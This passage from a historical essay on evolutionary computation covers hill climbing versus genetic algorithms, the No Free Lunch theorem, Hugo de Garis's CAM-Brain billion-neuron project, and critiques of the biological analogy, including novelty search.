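Koza answered Lang's four-page paper with a 24-page reply, *A Response to the ML-95 paper entitled "Hill climbing beats genetic search"* (1995). It was handed out on 11 July at the machine learning conference in Tahoe City, California, where Lang's paper appeared. Lang's title claimed a win on one problem, which was good reason to resist a general verdict, since a method that loses on one circuit may still win on larger or less regular ones. But Koza's original comparison had the same weakness, and used a much weaker rival method.

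Jones (1995), in *Crossover, Macromutation, and Population-Based Search*, proposed a test of whether crossover helps on a given problem. The experimenter replaces one parent in each crossover with a random string, which turns crossover into a large mutation. If the search does equally well, it gains nothing from exchanging parts between good candidates. Researchers who later tried this on program trees found that random partners worked as well as ordinary crossover or better.

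In *The Building Block Fallacy*, Thornton (1999) argued that theory should have led people to expect such failures. Holland's schema theorem guarantees the spread of good patterns only if they are short and their value does not depend on the rest of the string. But building blocks get longer as they combine, and the parts of a program or machine are useful mainly because of how they work together. For example, a branch that divides one number by another may be essential in one program and harmful in another.

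Thornton called this a contradiction, which is too strong. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so a pattern may spread even when the theorem does not guarantee it. The argument also does not explain R1 very well, because the blocks there were short and each added to the score independently. It is more convincing for genetic programming, where the parts interact much more. *The Fundamental Problem with the Building Block Hypothesis* (2008) went further, arguing that the hypothesis needs unacceptably strong assumptions about how fitness is distributed among the possible strings.

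### Multiplexers and job shops

In *Stochastic Hillclimbing as a Baseline Method for Evaluating Genetic Algorithms*, Juels and Wattenberg used problems that other researchers had chosen to show what genetic algorithms could do. One was Koza's 11-multiplexer, a logical function with three address inputs and eight data inputs. The address inputs form a binary number from 0 to 7, and a program must output the data input with that number. The program's fitness is the number of correct answers it gives over all 2,048 possible inputs.

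The climber began with a program consisting of a single input. At each step it replaced one randomly chosen part of the program tree with another input or operator, adding or removing branches where necessary, and kept the new program unless it scored worse. Koza had used a population of 4,000 programs. The table gives the share of runs that had found a correct program after a given number of evaluations:

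| Evaluations | Genetic programming | Hill climbing |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | not reported | 61% |
| 40,000 | 28% | 98% |
| 60,000 | 78% | 99% |
| 80,000 | 90% | 100% |

The climber needed 19,235 evaluations on average over 100 runs. Koza's method had averaged 46,667 in a separate series of 21 runs with slightly different selection.

Juels and Wattenberg found a likely reason. With their way of changing programs, every program with a less than perfect score has at least one possible change that does not lower it. This holds for any logical formula, so the hill climber can never get trapped on an isolated peak. A population was not necessary to solve the multiplexer problem, which had looked like an impressive test of evolution.

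The other problem was job-shop scheduling. Each job is a series of tasks that need particular machines in a particular order, and each machine can do only one task at a time. The aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. One standard test with ten jobs and ten machines had remained unsolved for more than 20 years.

Juels and Wattenberg compared their climber with a specialised genetic algorithm that other researchers had published in 1993. They then wrote a new genetic algorithm of their own. Each method had 150,000 evaluations per run, and lower times are better:

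| Average finishing time | 10 jobs, 10 machines | 20 jobs, 5 machines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Published genetic algorithm | 977 | 1,215 |
| Hill climbing | 965.6 | 1,204.9 |
| New genetic algorithm | 956.2 | 1,193.2 |
| Best known schedule | 930 | 1,165 |

The published algorithm and the climber encoded schedules differently, so the climber's win did not show that hill climbing was the better search method. The new genetic algorithm used the climber's encoding and a crossover modeled on the climber's moves. The climber moved one task marker to a random position in the list, while crossover moved one to the position it had in the other parent. With the same encoding, the genetic algorithm won by about 1%.

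This is some of the best evidence from these tests that breeding could help. But improving the encoding helped about as much, and people improved it by studying the problem, which is the kind of work that those who hoped to evolve a mind wanted to avoid.

### No Free Lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the No Free Lunch theorem. They proved that no search method is better than any other on average over all possible problems. The theorem assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of scores, with every possible assignment of scores to candidates equally likely. Under these conditions, any two methods that never test the same candidate twice have the same chance of obtaining any given sequence of scores.

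Suppose there are three candidates in a row, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, which gives eight possible problems. Two search methods each test two candidates, starting with A. The "local" method next tests A's neighbour B if A scored 1, and C otherwise. The "contrary" method next tests C if A scored 1, and B otherwise.

| Scores of A, B, C | Local method sees | Contrary method sees |
|---|---|---|
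| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Over the eight problems, each method sees the pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) twice each, for a total score of 8. Staying close to a good candidate is therefore no better over all eight problems than doing the reverse.

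Now suppose that neighbours tend to be alike, so that the two problems in which B differs from both A and C never occur. Over the remaining six, the local method scores 7 and the contrary method 5. The same local method now does better because its assumption about the problems is correct.

The theorem therefore rules out the claim that genetic algorithms are the best method for problems in general, including problems about which the user knows nothing, but they may still be better on the problems people want to solve. Almost all of the problems in Wolpert and Macready's average are random lists of scores with no pattern. For 64-bit strings, describing one such problem would take a table with about 18 quintillion entries. In scheduling jobs and designing circuits, by contrast, small changes often have small effects, and some parts work well in many designs.

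Belding noted that the theorem does not settle whether a genetic algorithm beats hill climbers on a particular class of problems. It also does not settle whether a genetic algorithm could evolve a mind. Natural evolution succeeded on the problems living things faced, so those problems presumably had a structure it could use. An experimenter who chooses a poor encoding or fitness function may lose that structure, and the theorem does not help in finding it.

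### Where crossover provably helps

Later mathematical work showed that crossover can make a large difference on some problems. In 1999 Thomas Jansen and Ingo Wegener analysed a task in which the score of a string of bits rises with the number of ones, drops sharply when the string is almost all ones, and is highest when every bit is a one. With 100 bits, for example, the score might rise up to 97 ones, be much lower at 98 and 99, and reach its maximum at 100.

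A search that has reached 97 ones in a 100-bit string must correct the last three zeros together. If mutation flips each bit with a probability of 1 in 100, the chance of flipping exactly those three is about 1 in 2.7 million. But if two parents with 97 ones have no zeros in the same place, they differ in six positions, and crossover that chooses each bit at random from either parent has a 1 in 64 chance of choosing the 1 at all six.

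This works only if the population still contains parents with different zeros. Selection and copying tend to make its members alike, which was also the problem on the Royal Road. Jansen and Wegener avoided this in their proof by using crossover very rarely, so that mutation had time to spread the zeros around. They later constructed "real royal road" problems, which a genetic algorithm with crossover solves in time that grows as a fixed power of the string's length. Methods that rely on mutation alone need exponentially longer.

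Benjamin Doerr, Edda Happ and Christian Klein found a less artificial case in 2008, the problem of computing the shortest route between every pair of cities on a map. Crossover can join a good route from A to B with a good route from B to C, so the building blocks have an obvious meaning. With n cities, an algorithm that used only mutation needed on the order of n⁴ steps, and crossover reduced this to roughly n³·⁵. A standard method designed for this problem needs only about n³.

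These proofs show that Holland was right that joining partial solutions can be powerful, but that it requires parts that remain useful when joined, a population that stays varied, and an encoding that lets crossover keep the parts intact. Someone trying to evolve intelligence cannot check these conditions beforehand.

Random-mutation hill climbing is itself a very simple kind of evolution, much like the one-parent, one-child method that Lawrence Fogel used in the 1960s. Its success in these tests counted against the belief that a population and crossover would reliably make the search powerful, but did not show how far mutation and selection could go with a good encoding and enough computing power.

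## The plan to evolve a billion-neuron brain by 2001

In 1993, Hugo de Garis began CAM-Brain, an eight-year project at the ATR laboratories near Kyoto to evolve an artificial brain with a billion neurons. Most artificial neural networks of the time had tens or hundreds. He expected to have enough computing power for the project within a few years. De Garis (1995) included both the number of neurons and the deadline in his title, *The Evolutionary Engineering of a Billion Neuron Artificial Brain by 2001*.

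De Garis promised a billion neurons, about 1% of the number in a human brain, and meant to use them to control a robot kitten and later household robots. He also expected machines far more intelligent than people, which he called "artilects", but only late in the twenty-first century.

De Garis got the idea from his doctoral work. In *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, a progress report from 1996, he describes a simulated four-legged creature called Lizzy. One evolved network made Lizzy walk straight, and others made it turn, peck at food or mate. Further networks detected prey, mates and predators, so that Lizzy could approach or flee. Almost every network he tried to evolve worked, but each one he added slowed the simulation. De Garis and Korkin (2001), in *An artificial brain*, report that his Macintosh could in practice handle only about a dozen networks. De Garis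 concluded that he could build a brain in the same way if he had much faster hardware.

### Growing a network from a string of instructions

"CAM" stands for cellular automata machine. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change state together at each tick of a clock. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and the states of its neighbours. Under one of de Garis's rules, a cell in state 1 changes to 5 at the next tick if it has a 5 on its left and a 2 on each of its other three sides. In effect, the 5 moves one cell to the right.

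De Garis used thousands of such rules to make trails grow across the grid like nerve fibres. Each trail is three cells wide, and growth signals travel along its middle. The genetic algorithm evolves the sequence of signals:

1. The program creates a population of chromosomes, each a sequence of growth signals. The two-dimensional version has six signals: extend, turn left, turn right, and three ways of splitting.
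2. It feeds one sequence into a short starting trail. Each signal takes effect when it reaches the end of the trail.
3. Some trails act as axons, which carry signals away from a neuron, and others as dendrites, which carry signals towards one. An axon and a dendrite that collide form a synapse.
4. When growth has finished, the program sends neural signals through the network. A signal weakens steadily as it travels along a dendrite, so the distance from synapse to neuron works like a connection weight.
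5. The program scores the network's output, and the genetic algorithm breeds from the sequences that grew the better networks.

The genotype is therefore a set of instructions for growing something, as in an animal, and not a list of the network's parts.

De Garis wrote a large part of the system, the rules for the cells, by hand rather than evolving it. The two-dimensional version needed more than 11,000 rules, even after he had confined the trails to a coarse grid to reduce the number of ways they could collide. He expected to need about 150,000 in three dimensions, where trails can grow past one another, and by April 1996 he had written more than 160,000.

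People also had to choose a task for each network and write its fitness function. Then they had to join the networks, which de Garis called modules, into a brain. His philosophy was "first build the tool, and then play with it", and he had no clear answer on whether to evolve one module, freeze it and evolve the next, or to evolve them together.

The two-dimensional version passed a few small tests. De Garis evolved networks that produced a constant signal or a regular wave, and a simple retina that measured the velocity of a line moving across 16 detectors. Evolving the wave network took a full day on a workstation. Growing and testing a single network of four neurons took 6.6 minutes.

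### "Complexity independence"

De Garis was confident that evolution could build systems nobody could design, because of what he called the "complexity independence" of evolutionary algorithms. He argued that as long as fitness keeps increasing, "the internal complexity of the evolving system is irrelevant". He expected this principle to underlie most technologies of the twenty-first century.

Thompson's chip, which puzzled its own maker, partly supports him. But his argument holds only if fitness keeps increasing. In many 1990s experiments, fitness stopped increasing because the population had become too uniform or because no small change earned a higher score. Complexity can make this more likely, since a larger system has more ways to go wrong and its parts depend more on one another.

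De Garis's own forecast shows how much he was assuming. He estimated how long it would take to evolve networks of different sizes:

| Neurons | Hardware | Estimated time |
|---:|---|---:|
| 4 | 1 workstation | 4.6 days |
| 4 | 1 cellular automata machine of 1995 | 50 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 such machines | 3.5 hours |
| 1 million | 10 such machines | 5 months |
| 1 million | 10 machines of 2001 | 13.6 hours |
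| 1 billion | 100 machines of 2001 | 2 months |

Every row assumes a population of 10 and a run of 100 generations, or 1,000 tests. Each test takes longer as the network grows, but the number of tests is the same for four neurons as for a billion. De Garis called the figures lower bounds because they left out human thinking time and the need to evolve a brain in stages. He did not allow for a larger network needing a longer search. When his group later evolved modules of about 1,000 neurons, a run took up to 60,000 tests.

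He expected steady progress because in three dimensions each neuron might have hundreds of synapses, so losing one would make little difference, and small changes to the network would cause small changes in fitness. To check that neurons could grow that many connections, he evolved pairs of neurons, using the number of synapses they formed as the fitness score. Doubling the space available to them roughly doubled the number. However, this task is like maximising the number of ones in a string of bits, because each new synapse raises the score. The test showed that neurons could grow many connections, but not that fitness would keep rising on a task such as recognising a face.

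De Garis thought it would probably be impractical to evolve all of the kitten's behaviours at once, so he planned to add them one after another instead of relying on complexity independence for the whole brain.

### Promised and delivered

For a while, the project's most visible product was a set of posters. One, from early 1996, covered eight square metres and showed 100,000 neurons that a cellular automata machine had grown. De Garis expected the world to "sit up and take notice". In *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (1997), he announced circuits containing 10 million neurons and said he expected to reach a billion on time. These numbers measured how much wiring the group could grow, but not what the wiring could do.

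To go faster, the group needed a purpose-built machine. Tens of thousands of rules would not fit into electronic circuits, so the group adopted a much simpler model. Each cell now held its own growth instructions from the start, and neural signals were one bit long instead of eight. *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains* (de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, 2000) describes the resulting module, a cube of 13,824 cells with room for 1,152 neurons. Its chromosome had 91,008 bits.

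Michael Korkin's company, Genobyte, built the CAM-Brain Machine in Colorado from 72 reprogrammable chips of the same general kind as Thompson's. It ran the genetic algorithm on one module at a time and stored the best result in memory. Once the memory held enough modules, the machine was supposed to run them all together as a brain.

The group's figures changed as the design did:

| Date and status | Neurons | Modules | Neurons per module | Cell updates per second |
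|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1996, forecast for 2001 | 1 billion | tens of thousands | not stated | 51 billion |
| 1997, plan for the kitten | about 1 million | 10,000 | about 100 | over 120 billion |
| December 1998, specification | 37.7 million | 32,768 | up to 1,152 | 114 to 152 billion |
| November 1999, specification | 74.5 million | 64,640 | up to 1,152 | 131 billion |

The new machine was about 650 times faster than the one the group had used in 1995, which updated 200 million cells a second. It was also more than twice as fast as de Garis had forecast for a single machine in 2001. A long run that had taken 69 minutes now took about six seconds.

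The neuron counts are less impressive than they look. The last figure is the capacity of the memory, calculated by multiplying 64,640 places for modules by 1,152 places for neurons, and even this was only about 7% of the promised billion. In the report they wrote in December 1998, de Garis and colleagues said the billion was "still reachable if we really want". In 1999, de Garis called it the "original aim" in *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*. His article in Times Higher Education around the end of that year assigned the billion neurons to a second machine, which nobody had yet built.

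The first machine was late as well. In January 1997, Leitl (1997), in *"CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)" Contract Signed!*, reported that the group expected it to be ready that summer. By December the expected date was the summer of 1998, according to the message *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*. Research on the machine began in December 1999. De Garis (1997), in *Maximizing Evolution Speed & CAM-Brain Machine*, expected further machines to cost about $70,000 each, but by 2000 the price was $400,000 to $500,000.

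At six seconds each, the machine could have evolved the 64,000 modules needed to fill its memory in less than a week. Evolution was now so fast that writing fitness functions had become the main task. De Garis and Korkin estimated that a person would need half an hour to think up each module's function and fitness measure, or 32,000 hours for all of them, and expected this to occupy 16 people for two years.

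### What the modules could do

While they waited for the machine, de Garis and colleagues tested its design in software. They evolved a module that computed "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. The module took about 20 generations to evolve and scored 240 out of 256, losing most of the missing points because signals needed time to cross the cube. Another module, with about 150 neurons, worked as a timer that stayed silent for 30 ticks, fired for 20 and fell silent again. Evolution produced a perfect version in about 150 generations.

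De Garis and colleagues were proudest of a motion detector. They compared it to cells in the cat visual system that respond to lines at a particular angle, which the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had discovered. When a line moved down a grid of 144 input neurons, the module produced 35 more pulses over 90 ticks than when it received random dots. This is a useful result for a circuit that nobody designed, but it does not justify the comparison with cats, because the test did not include lines at other angles or lines moving the other way. It showed only that the module could distinguish one moving line from noise.

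In *CoDi Technique*, Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues (1999) reported evolving a simple memory. Four pulses on one input made it start firing, and four on the other made it stop. It responded correctly in all 32 test cases that the researchers had kept out of the evolution, which is better evidence than most of the modules had. Buller and colleagues argued that the technique was a key to "strong Artificial Intelligence", but one bit of memory is far from that.

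The group also ran into the limits of a single module. When de Garis and Korkin evolved one to reproduce a random curve, its output followed the curve fairly well for a while and then diverged from it. They called the amount a module could handle its "evolvable capacity". For a longer movement, they planned to cut the curve into slices and evolve a separate module for each one. This was sensible engineering, but the complexity of the task did matter, because a person had to divide the problem once fitness stopped rising.

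### The robot kitten

The kitten, called Robokoneko (Japanese for "robot child cat"), would show the public what the brain could do. De Garis and colleagues admitted they chose a kitten partly to attract media attention and further funding. The kitten was designed to be about 25 centimetres long, with 23 motors, a camera for eyes and microphones for ears. The machine was too big to fit inside, so it would control the kitten by radio.

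Movement was the hardest part to evolve. A long run required up to 60,000 tests, which would take a real robot far too long. The group decided to evolve the movements in a commercial physics simulator, although this gave up the speed for which they had built the machine. *Building Artificial Brains* (McLennan, 1999), a paper for a university course on hope and hype in AI, describes the results up to March 1999, when nobody had yet built a physical kitten. Even the simulator was too slow for the full kitten, so the researchers used a simpler body made of blocks and entered approximate starting values by hand. The block kitten could walk, veer left, bow, stretch, arch its back and do the breast stroke.

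McLennan was impressed by the machine and thought the kitten might be ready by 2001. But the paper points out a contradiction in the plan. De Garis held that a module of 1,000 neurons was too complex for people to design, yet he expected people to design the connections between 32,000 modules. McLennan found it odd that nobody seemed to have considered evolving those connections as well. De Garis had raised the possibility in 1996 but had not worked out how to do it.

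The kitten's completion date kept moving. In 1997, de Garis expected to have its body by the end of the year and its brain in 1998. Berkeley Lab's *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware* reported in January 1999 that the first brain-building machine was about two months away. About a year later, de Garis and Korkin expected the kitten to take about two more years.

### Starlab

De Garis moved to Starlab, a private research laboratory in Brussels, in February 2000. That month he wrote in an email to an enquirer (*Re*, de Garis 2000) that he did not yet have "any experience on putting many modules together", and that working out how to do so was now his biggest challenge. He also wrote that he did not know how his evolved circuits worked and in many ways did not care, since each was too complex and there would be too many of them.

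Broderick (2002), in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, reproduced de Garis's account of what happened next. Starlab agreed to buy a machine for $500,000 and received it in the summer of 2000. The building had poor air-conditioning, and switching on the machine often cut off the power. The machine worked well after the laboratory moved to a larger building. But Starlab had not paid the full price, and the machine's designer, who had access to it over the internet, eventually switched it off. De Garis had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and did not want to confront its chief executive. The laboratory went bankrupt in mid-2001.

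De Garis had seen the machine running for only about a month. He blamed both men for the project's end, and the account gives only his side of the dispute. Four machines existed by then, one in Japan, two in Europe and one with its designer in the United States. He supposed most of them were sitting unused.

### Money or method

De Garis thought the idea was sound and that lack of money had stopped it. He wrote that brain building "could have happened in 2001/2002". The bankruptcy ended the work at an early stage. De Garis, Buller and colleagues (2001), in *Initial evolvability experiments on the CAM-brain machines (CBMs)*, had only begun to test how well single modules evolved on the machine itself. Nobody found out whether thousands of modules could control a robot kitten, so the project's end does not show that they could not.

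Money does not explain why the group had made so little progress on joining modules, since ATR had supported the project for more than six years. By December 1998 the group had software for simulating systems of several modules, so it could have started with ten modules without waiting for the machine. Lizzy, which de Garis had built on a Macintosh before the project began, already combined about a dozen networks to find food and escape predators. The project made modules much faster to evolve, but its published results show little progress beyond Lizzy in combining them.

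*Hugo de Garis*, an admiring profile on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website, noted another difficulty. The machine's user had to specify exactly which outputs a network should give for each input. This is easy for a timer, but nobody can write such a list for getting on with other minds. De Garis had argued that evolution could build what people did not understand, but he conceded to the profile's author that "real AI" was many decades away because people did not know what an idea was or how the brain stored memories. He expected progress to come from scanning the brain.

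More money would probably have produced more modules and perhaps an entertaining robot kitten. But it would not have given the project a way to score general intelligence, or a reason to think that separately evolved skills would combine to produce it. People still had to decide which abilities the brain needed and how they should work together, and de Garis had hoped to build the brain without having to understand these things.

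After Starlab, de Garis became an associate professor in Utah and turned to quantum computing. He predicted that it would largely "kill off" evolutionary computation, because a quantum computer could process every possible chromosome at once. He was again expecting hardware to solve a search problem. A quantum computer can represent all the candidates together, but reading out the result gives only one of them. If the search has no structure to exploit, the best possible quantum method cuts the number of tests to roughly the square root of the number of candidates. A 91,008-bit chromosome would still require about 2⁴⁵⁵⁰⁴ tests.

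De Garis soon returned to evolved modules. *MULTI-MOD* (de Garis and Batty, 2004) presented software for running a brain of 10,000 evolved modules on an ordinary PC. He had planned the same number of modules for the kitten in 1997. In 2008 he was starting another brain-building project, and his first task was again to choose a type of neural network that would evolve well.

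## Why critics called the biological analogy crude, 1996 to 2015

De Garis expected artificial evolution to produce a brain because natural evolution had already done so. From the mid-1990s, critics asked how much a genetic algorithm had in common with the process that produced real brains. Some of their objections apply to any attempt to evolve a mind in a computer, and others only to genetic algorithms as most people used them, with a fixed scoring rule and a simple encoding.

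### Toffoli's camera

Toffoli, an engineer at Boston University, wrote his critique for a collection in honour of John Holland. He thought genetic algorithms were superb for open-ended exploration but no better than their rivals when an engineer needed a particular design. He attributed this to the engineer's need to say in advance what to build, rather than to the slow computers or immature software that supporters could blame.

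Toffoli called it a statistical fallacy to expect evolution to do as well on demand as it does in the wild. Natural selection favoured the cheetah's ancestors for leaving more descendants, which they might have done through stealth or a different metabolism instead of speed. A breeder who insists on speed from the start rules out those other solutions and may end up with nothing remarkable.

The same reasoning applies to human intelligence. Selection did not aim at it, and most species do well without it.

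Toffoli then imagines trying to evolve a film camera from a supply of assorted materials. A camera needs a lens, a shutter, a light-tight case and a way to move the film. The fitness function has to meet three requirements:

1. It must reward useful intermediate steps, in a suitable order, all the way to the finished camera.
2. It must not lead the search to things that look like cameras but do not work.
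3. Writing it must take much less knowledge and effort than designing the camera.

Suppose the fitness function rewards only sharp photographs. A good lens in a case that leaks light then scores no better than a heap of scrap, so the search gets no guidance until it produces a whole working camera by chance. The experimenter can help by giving points for intermediate steps, such as a lens that focuses or a case that keeps out light. But someone who can list those steps already knows much of what it takes to design a camera. Friedberg's group had met a similar problem in 1959, when its machine succeeded after people had split the task into parts.

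The dilemma does not arise for every design. Toffoli accepts that evolution can quickly produce a single component, such as a lens, from a simple description of its function. Koza's filters had many components, but their fitness function gave partial credit at each frequency without containing a plan of a filter. The difficulty is greatest for things that do nothing useful until several parts work together.

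Animals seem to benefit from having a little intelligence, but nobody knew how to score such a small amount.

### Races that nobody steers

Toffoli argued that natural evolution also does little when the standard of success stays fixed. The average species lasts a few million years and hardly changes in that time. So he did not think nature's advantage came mainly from a richer set of genetic operations.

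Changes in climate or landscape do not help much either. Species adjust slightly to slow changes and die out when changes are too sudden. Changes at a manageable speed can drive fast evolution, but if they go back and forth, their effects mostly cancel out. After 10,000 equal steps in random directions, for example, a species would typically be only about 100 steps from where it began.

The exception is a species whose surroundings consist largely of other living things. A tree that outgrows its neighbours gets more light and leaves more offspring, so the whole forest becomes taller. The height a tree needs to succeed therefore keeps rising, but only as fast as the trees can evolve to match it. Such competition can also limit itself. If crabs become too good at crushing oysters, oysters become scarce and strong claws become less useful. Toffoli thought that brief periods of such evolution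 might account for most evolutionary change.

Such a race is of little use to an engineer who has been hired to deliver a particular design, because nobody knows where it will lead. People who want to evolve a mind have more freedom, since many designs would do. But they still need a race that favours intelligence, and the one among forest trees favoured only height.

Toffoli's argument is therefore stronger against genetic algorithms as engineers used them, with a fixed fitness function, than against a simulated world in which each creature's fitness depends on the other creatures.

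### A world without a fitness function

Some researchers had already proposed building such a world. In *The Evolutionary Emergence route to Artificial Intelligence*, a master's dissertation at the University of Sussex, Channon (1996) argued that people do not understand intelligence well enough to program it or even specify it, so any fitness function for it would be a guess. Natural evolution has no explicit fitness function, and Channon thought that leaving one out was the best hope for an AI that could cope with new situations as people and ants do.

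Channon also argued that de Garis's billion-neuron brain would be of little use for evolving intelligence, because it would be a single brain with no suitable way of interacting with other intelligences at electronic speed.

A 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman encouraged him. Their simulated creatures fed on two farms where summer came at different times, and a farm yielded less if creatures had recently eaten too much or too little there. Two groups evolved that nobody had programmed. "Farmers" stayed on one farm, while "nomads" travelled between the two to reach each in its summer. When the experimenters tested the groups separately, farmers could survive alone, but nomads needed farmers to keep the farms productive.

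Channon's own world was usually a grid of 20 by 20 squares, with room for 400 creatures, each controlled by a neural network. The network's first five outputs made the creature try to mate with the one in front, try to kill the one in front, turn left, turn right or move forward. Its inputs were copies of the outputs of the creature in front. Any further outputs had no fixed effect, but other creatures could detect them, so they might come to serve as signals.

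Most runs followed a similar course. The creatures bred at random until their genotypes were long enough to contain working instructions for growing a network. Some then did well by spinning around and mating with everything they met, and others by spinning and killing. Creatures that moved forward as they killed destroyed some of the spinners. As the killers emptied parts of the grid, networks evolved with internal loops, which kept a creature active when it had no neighbours to stimulate it. Channon sometimes thought he saw creatures recognise and spare their own kind, but their networks had too many connections for him to be sure.

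Very efficient killers usually wiped out most of the population quickly and then died themselves, probably killed by creatures that spun on the spot. The few survivors could not move, so evolution stopped. Channon called the project a "probable success" because some of the behaviour was intelligent, if only at a very low level.

Channon's experiment supports the claim that useful behaviour can evolve without a score, as results from Tierra had already suggested. But removing the score did not keep evolution going, and he still influenced what evolved by supplying mating and killing as ready-made actions.

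Other worlds of this kind ran longer. In PolyWorld, which Larry Yaeger presented in 1994, simulated animals evolved to flock and forage, but innovation eventually seemed to slow down. Channon's later system, Geb, passed a statistical test for open-ended evolution that Bedau and colleagues had developed, but according to Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), its results did not appear to match the variety or complexity of nature.

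### Rewarding novelty

Lehman and Stanley proposed a simpler way to do without a target. They thought fitness functions often steer the search in the wrong direction, and compared this to a finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when people try to pull their fingers out. The way to escape is to push the fingers further in, which looks like a step away from the goal. Lehman and Stanley argued that the more ambitious the goal, the harder it is to write a score that rewards the steps leading to it.

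Their method, novelty search, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The program checks whether a candidate has reached the goal, but getting closer to it earns nothing. The novelty score is:

ρ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

Here d₁ to dₖ are the distances from the candidate's behaviour to the k most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier discoveries. If k is 3, a candidate at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from its nearest neighbours scores 2, while one at distances of 20, 30 and 40 scores 30 and is much more likely to breed.

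The main test used a simulated robot in a maze with dead ends that came close to the goal. A robot scored more for finishing nearer to the goal in the fitness-based runs, and for finishing farther from where other robots had finished in the novelty runs. Both kinds of run used NEAT, a neuroevolution program that starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. Lehman and Stanley also tried assigning scores at random, and ran a second experiment in which a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could.

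| Test | Fitness | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easier maze, runs that succeeded | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Easier maze, average evaluations | 56,334 | 18,274 | not given |
| Harder maze, runs that succeeded | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Harder maze with two walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |
| Walking, average distance | 2.88 m | 4.04 m | not tested |
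| Walking, best distance | 6.8 m | 13.7 m | not tested |

In the harder maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than scoring at random. Robots got stuck in dead ends because leaving one meant moving away from the goal. The walking robot had a similar problem. More than 40% of the fitness-based runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic walk.

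A robot in a closed maze soon has to learn to get around walls to finish somewhere new. With two of the outer walls removed, it can wander into empty space in a slightly different direction each time, so its behavior counts as novel even though it learns nothing about mazes.

The results also depend on what the experimenter counts as different. Lehman and Stanley tried describing each robot by 200 positions along its route, and novelty search worked about as well as before. When they described it only by its final distance from the goal, success in the harder maze fell to 11 of 40 runs. Robots that ended in different places but equally far from the goal now counted as the same, so the program could miss a useful discovery.

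This partly answers Toffoli, because nobody had to list the steps to the goal, which the designer of the camera's fitness function would have to do. But the experimenter still needs a measure of difference that fits the task and a setting that limits the possible differences. A program aimed at general AI could differ in far more useless ways than a robot outside a maze could.

Lehman and Stanley acknowledged that the method would not always work. They suggested defining open-ended evolution as the continual production of novelty, although the more common definition required new adaptations. By their definition, the maze program could count as open-ended if it kept producing robots that stop in slightly different places. They admitted that people would find this underwhelming.

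### What the algorithm leaves out

Other critics thought the standard genetic algorithm relied on an old-fashioned picture of evolution. In *Computational Evolution*, a set of teaching notes from Dublin City University, Humphrys compared the algorithm to the Victorian idea of a fair test in which the best survive. Modern biologists also study organisms that survive as parasites or freeloaders, through partnerships with other species, or because an accident wiped out their competitors. Humphrys thought artificial life, with its simulated ecologies, was closer to this modern view.

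In *From artificial evolution to computational evolution*, published in a leading genetics journal, Banzhaf, Beslon, Christensen and six colleagues (2006) wrote that the basic assumptions of evolutionary algorithms were outdated. They proposed a new field, "computational evolution", that would base its algorithms on current molecular and evolutionary biology. They were trying to improve the analogy rather than abandon it, and they hoped the new field would solve problems that had seemed intractable.

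Development is one of the largest omissions. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold 6 billion bits, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections, so the genome cannot list them one by one. Channon described genes as a recipe rather than a blueprint. The same instructions can build many similar structures, and a spare copy can evolve a new use while the original keeps its old one.

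Researchers had begun to imitate this well before 2006. In 1990 Kitano evolved rules for growing a table of a network's connections. Growth starts with a single symbol, and each step replaces every symbol with a block of four. Ten steps would produce a table with more than a million entries, although the genotype contains only the replacement rules. Kitano got better results this way than by listing the connections directly. However, he tested the method only on simple networks, and Channon thought that their performance still came mostly from gradient descent.

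Channon's creatures also grew from instructions. Each network started as two neurons, which could divide up to four times, and a neuron's connections helped determine which rule it followed. Dellaert's *Toward a Biologically Defensible Model of Development* (1995) combined gene regulation, in which genes switch one another on and off, with the growth of a body and nervous system. De Garis's growth signals were another example. Critics were therefore right that ordinary genetic algorithms left out this biology, but some researchers who hoped to evolve intelligence did include some of it.

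Adding more biological detail to genetic algorithms has had mixed results. Miikkulainen and Forrest (2021), in *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation*, report that encodings with a growth process often perform no better than direct ones, and that attempts to add paired chromosomes and dominant genes have not been particularly successful. Hillis used paired chromosomes to evolve sorting networks, but he did not show that they contributed to his results.

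Miikkulainen and Forrest think the attempts to imitate development were still too simple because they allowed little interaction between a growing organism and its surroundings. This may be right, but it is hard to test, because a supporter can blame almost any failure on some piece of biology that the program left out.

Some critics give specific reasons to change how selection works. Most evolutionary algorithms use small populations and strong selection because people want results quickly. Strong selection soon removes changes that have no effect or are slightly harmful. In nature, large populations under weaker selection can keep such changes for a long time, and some of them later make an important improvement possible. Copying this would require much more computation, but no new biological theory.

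### Partnerships and larger wholes

A harder problem is that life has repeatedly changed what counts as an individual, as when cells joined to form animals and some animals formed societies. Biologists call these changes major transitions. Miikkulainen and Forrest conclude that evolutionary computation has not yet produced one, although people have imitated the results by hand.

In one project, evolution produced networks that made simulated creatures run, turn and hit. People packaged these networks as modules. Evolution used the modules to build pursuit, evasion and attack, then combined those into fight-or-flight behaviour. People created these levels, though evolution produced much of the behaviour within each one. The kitten project had a similar problem joining its modules.

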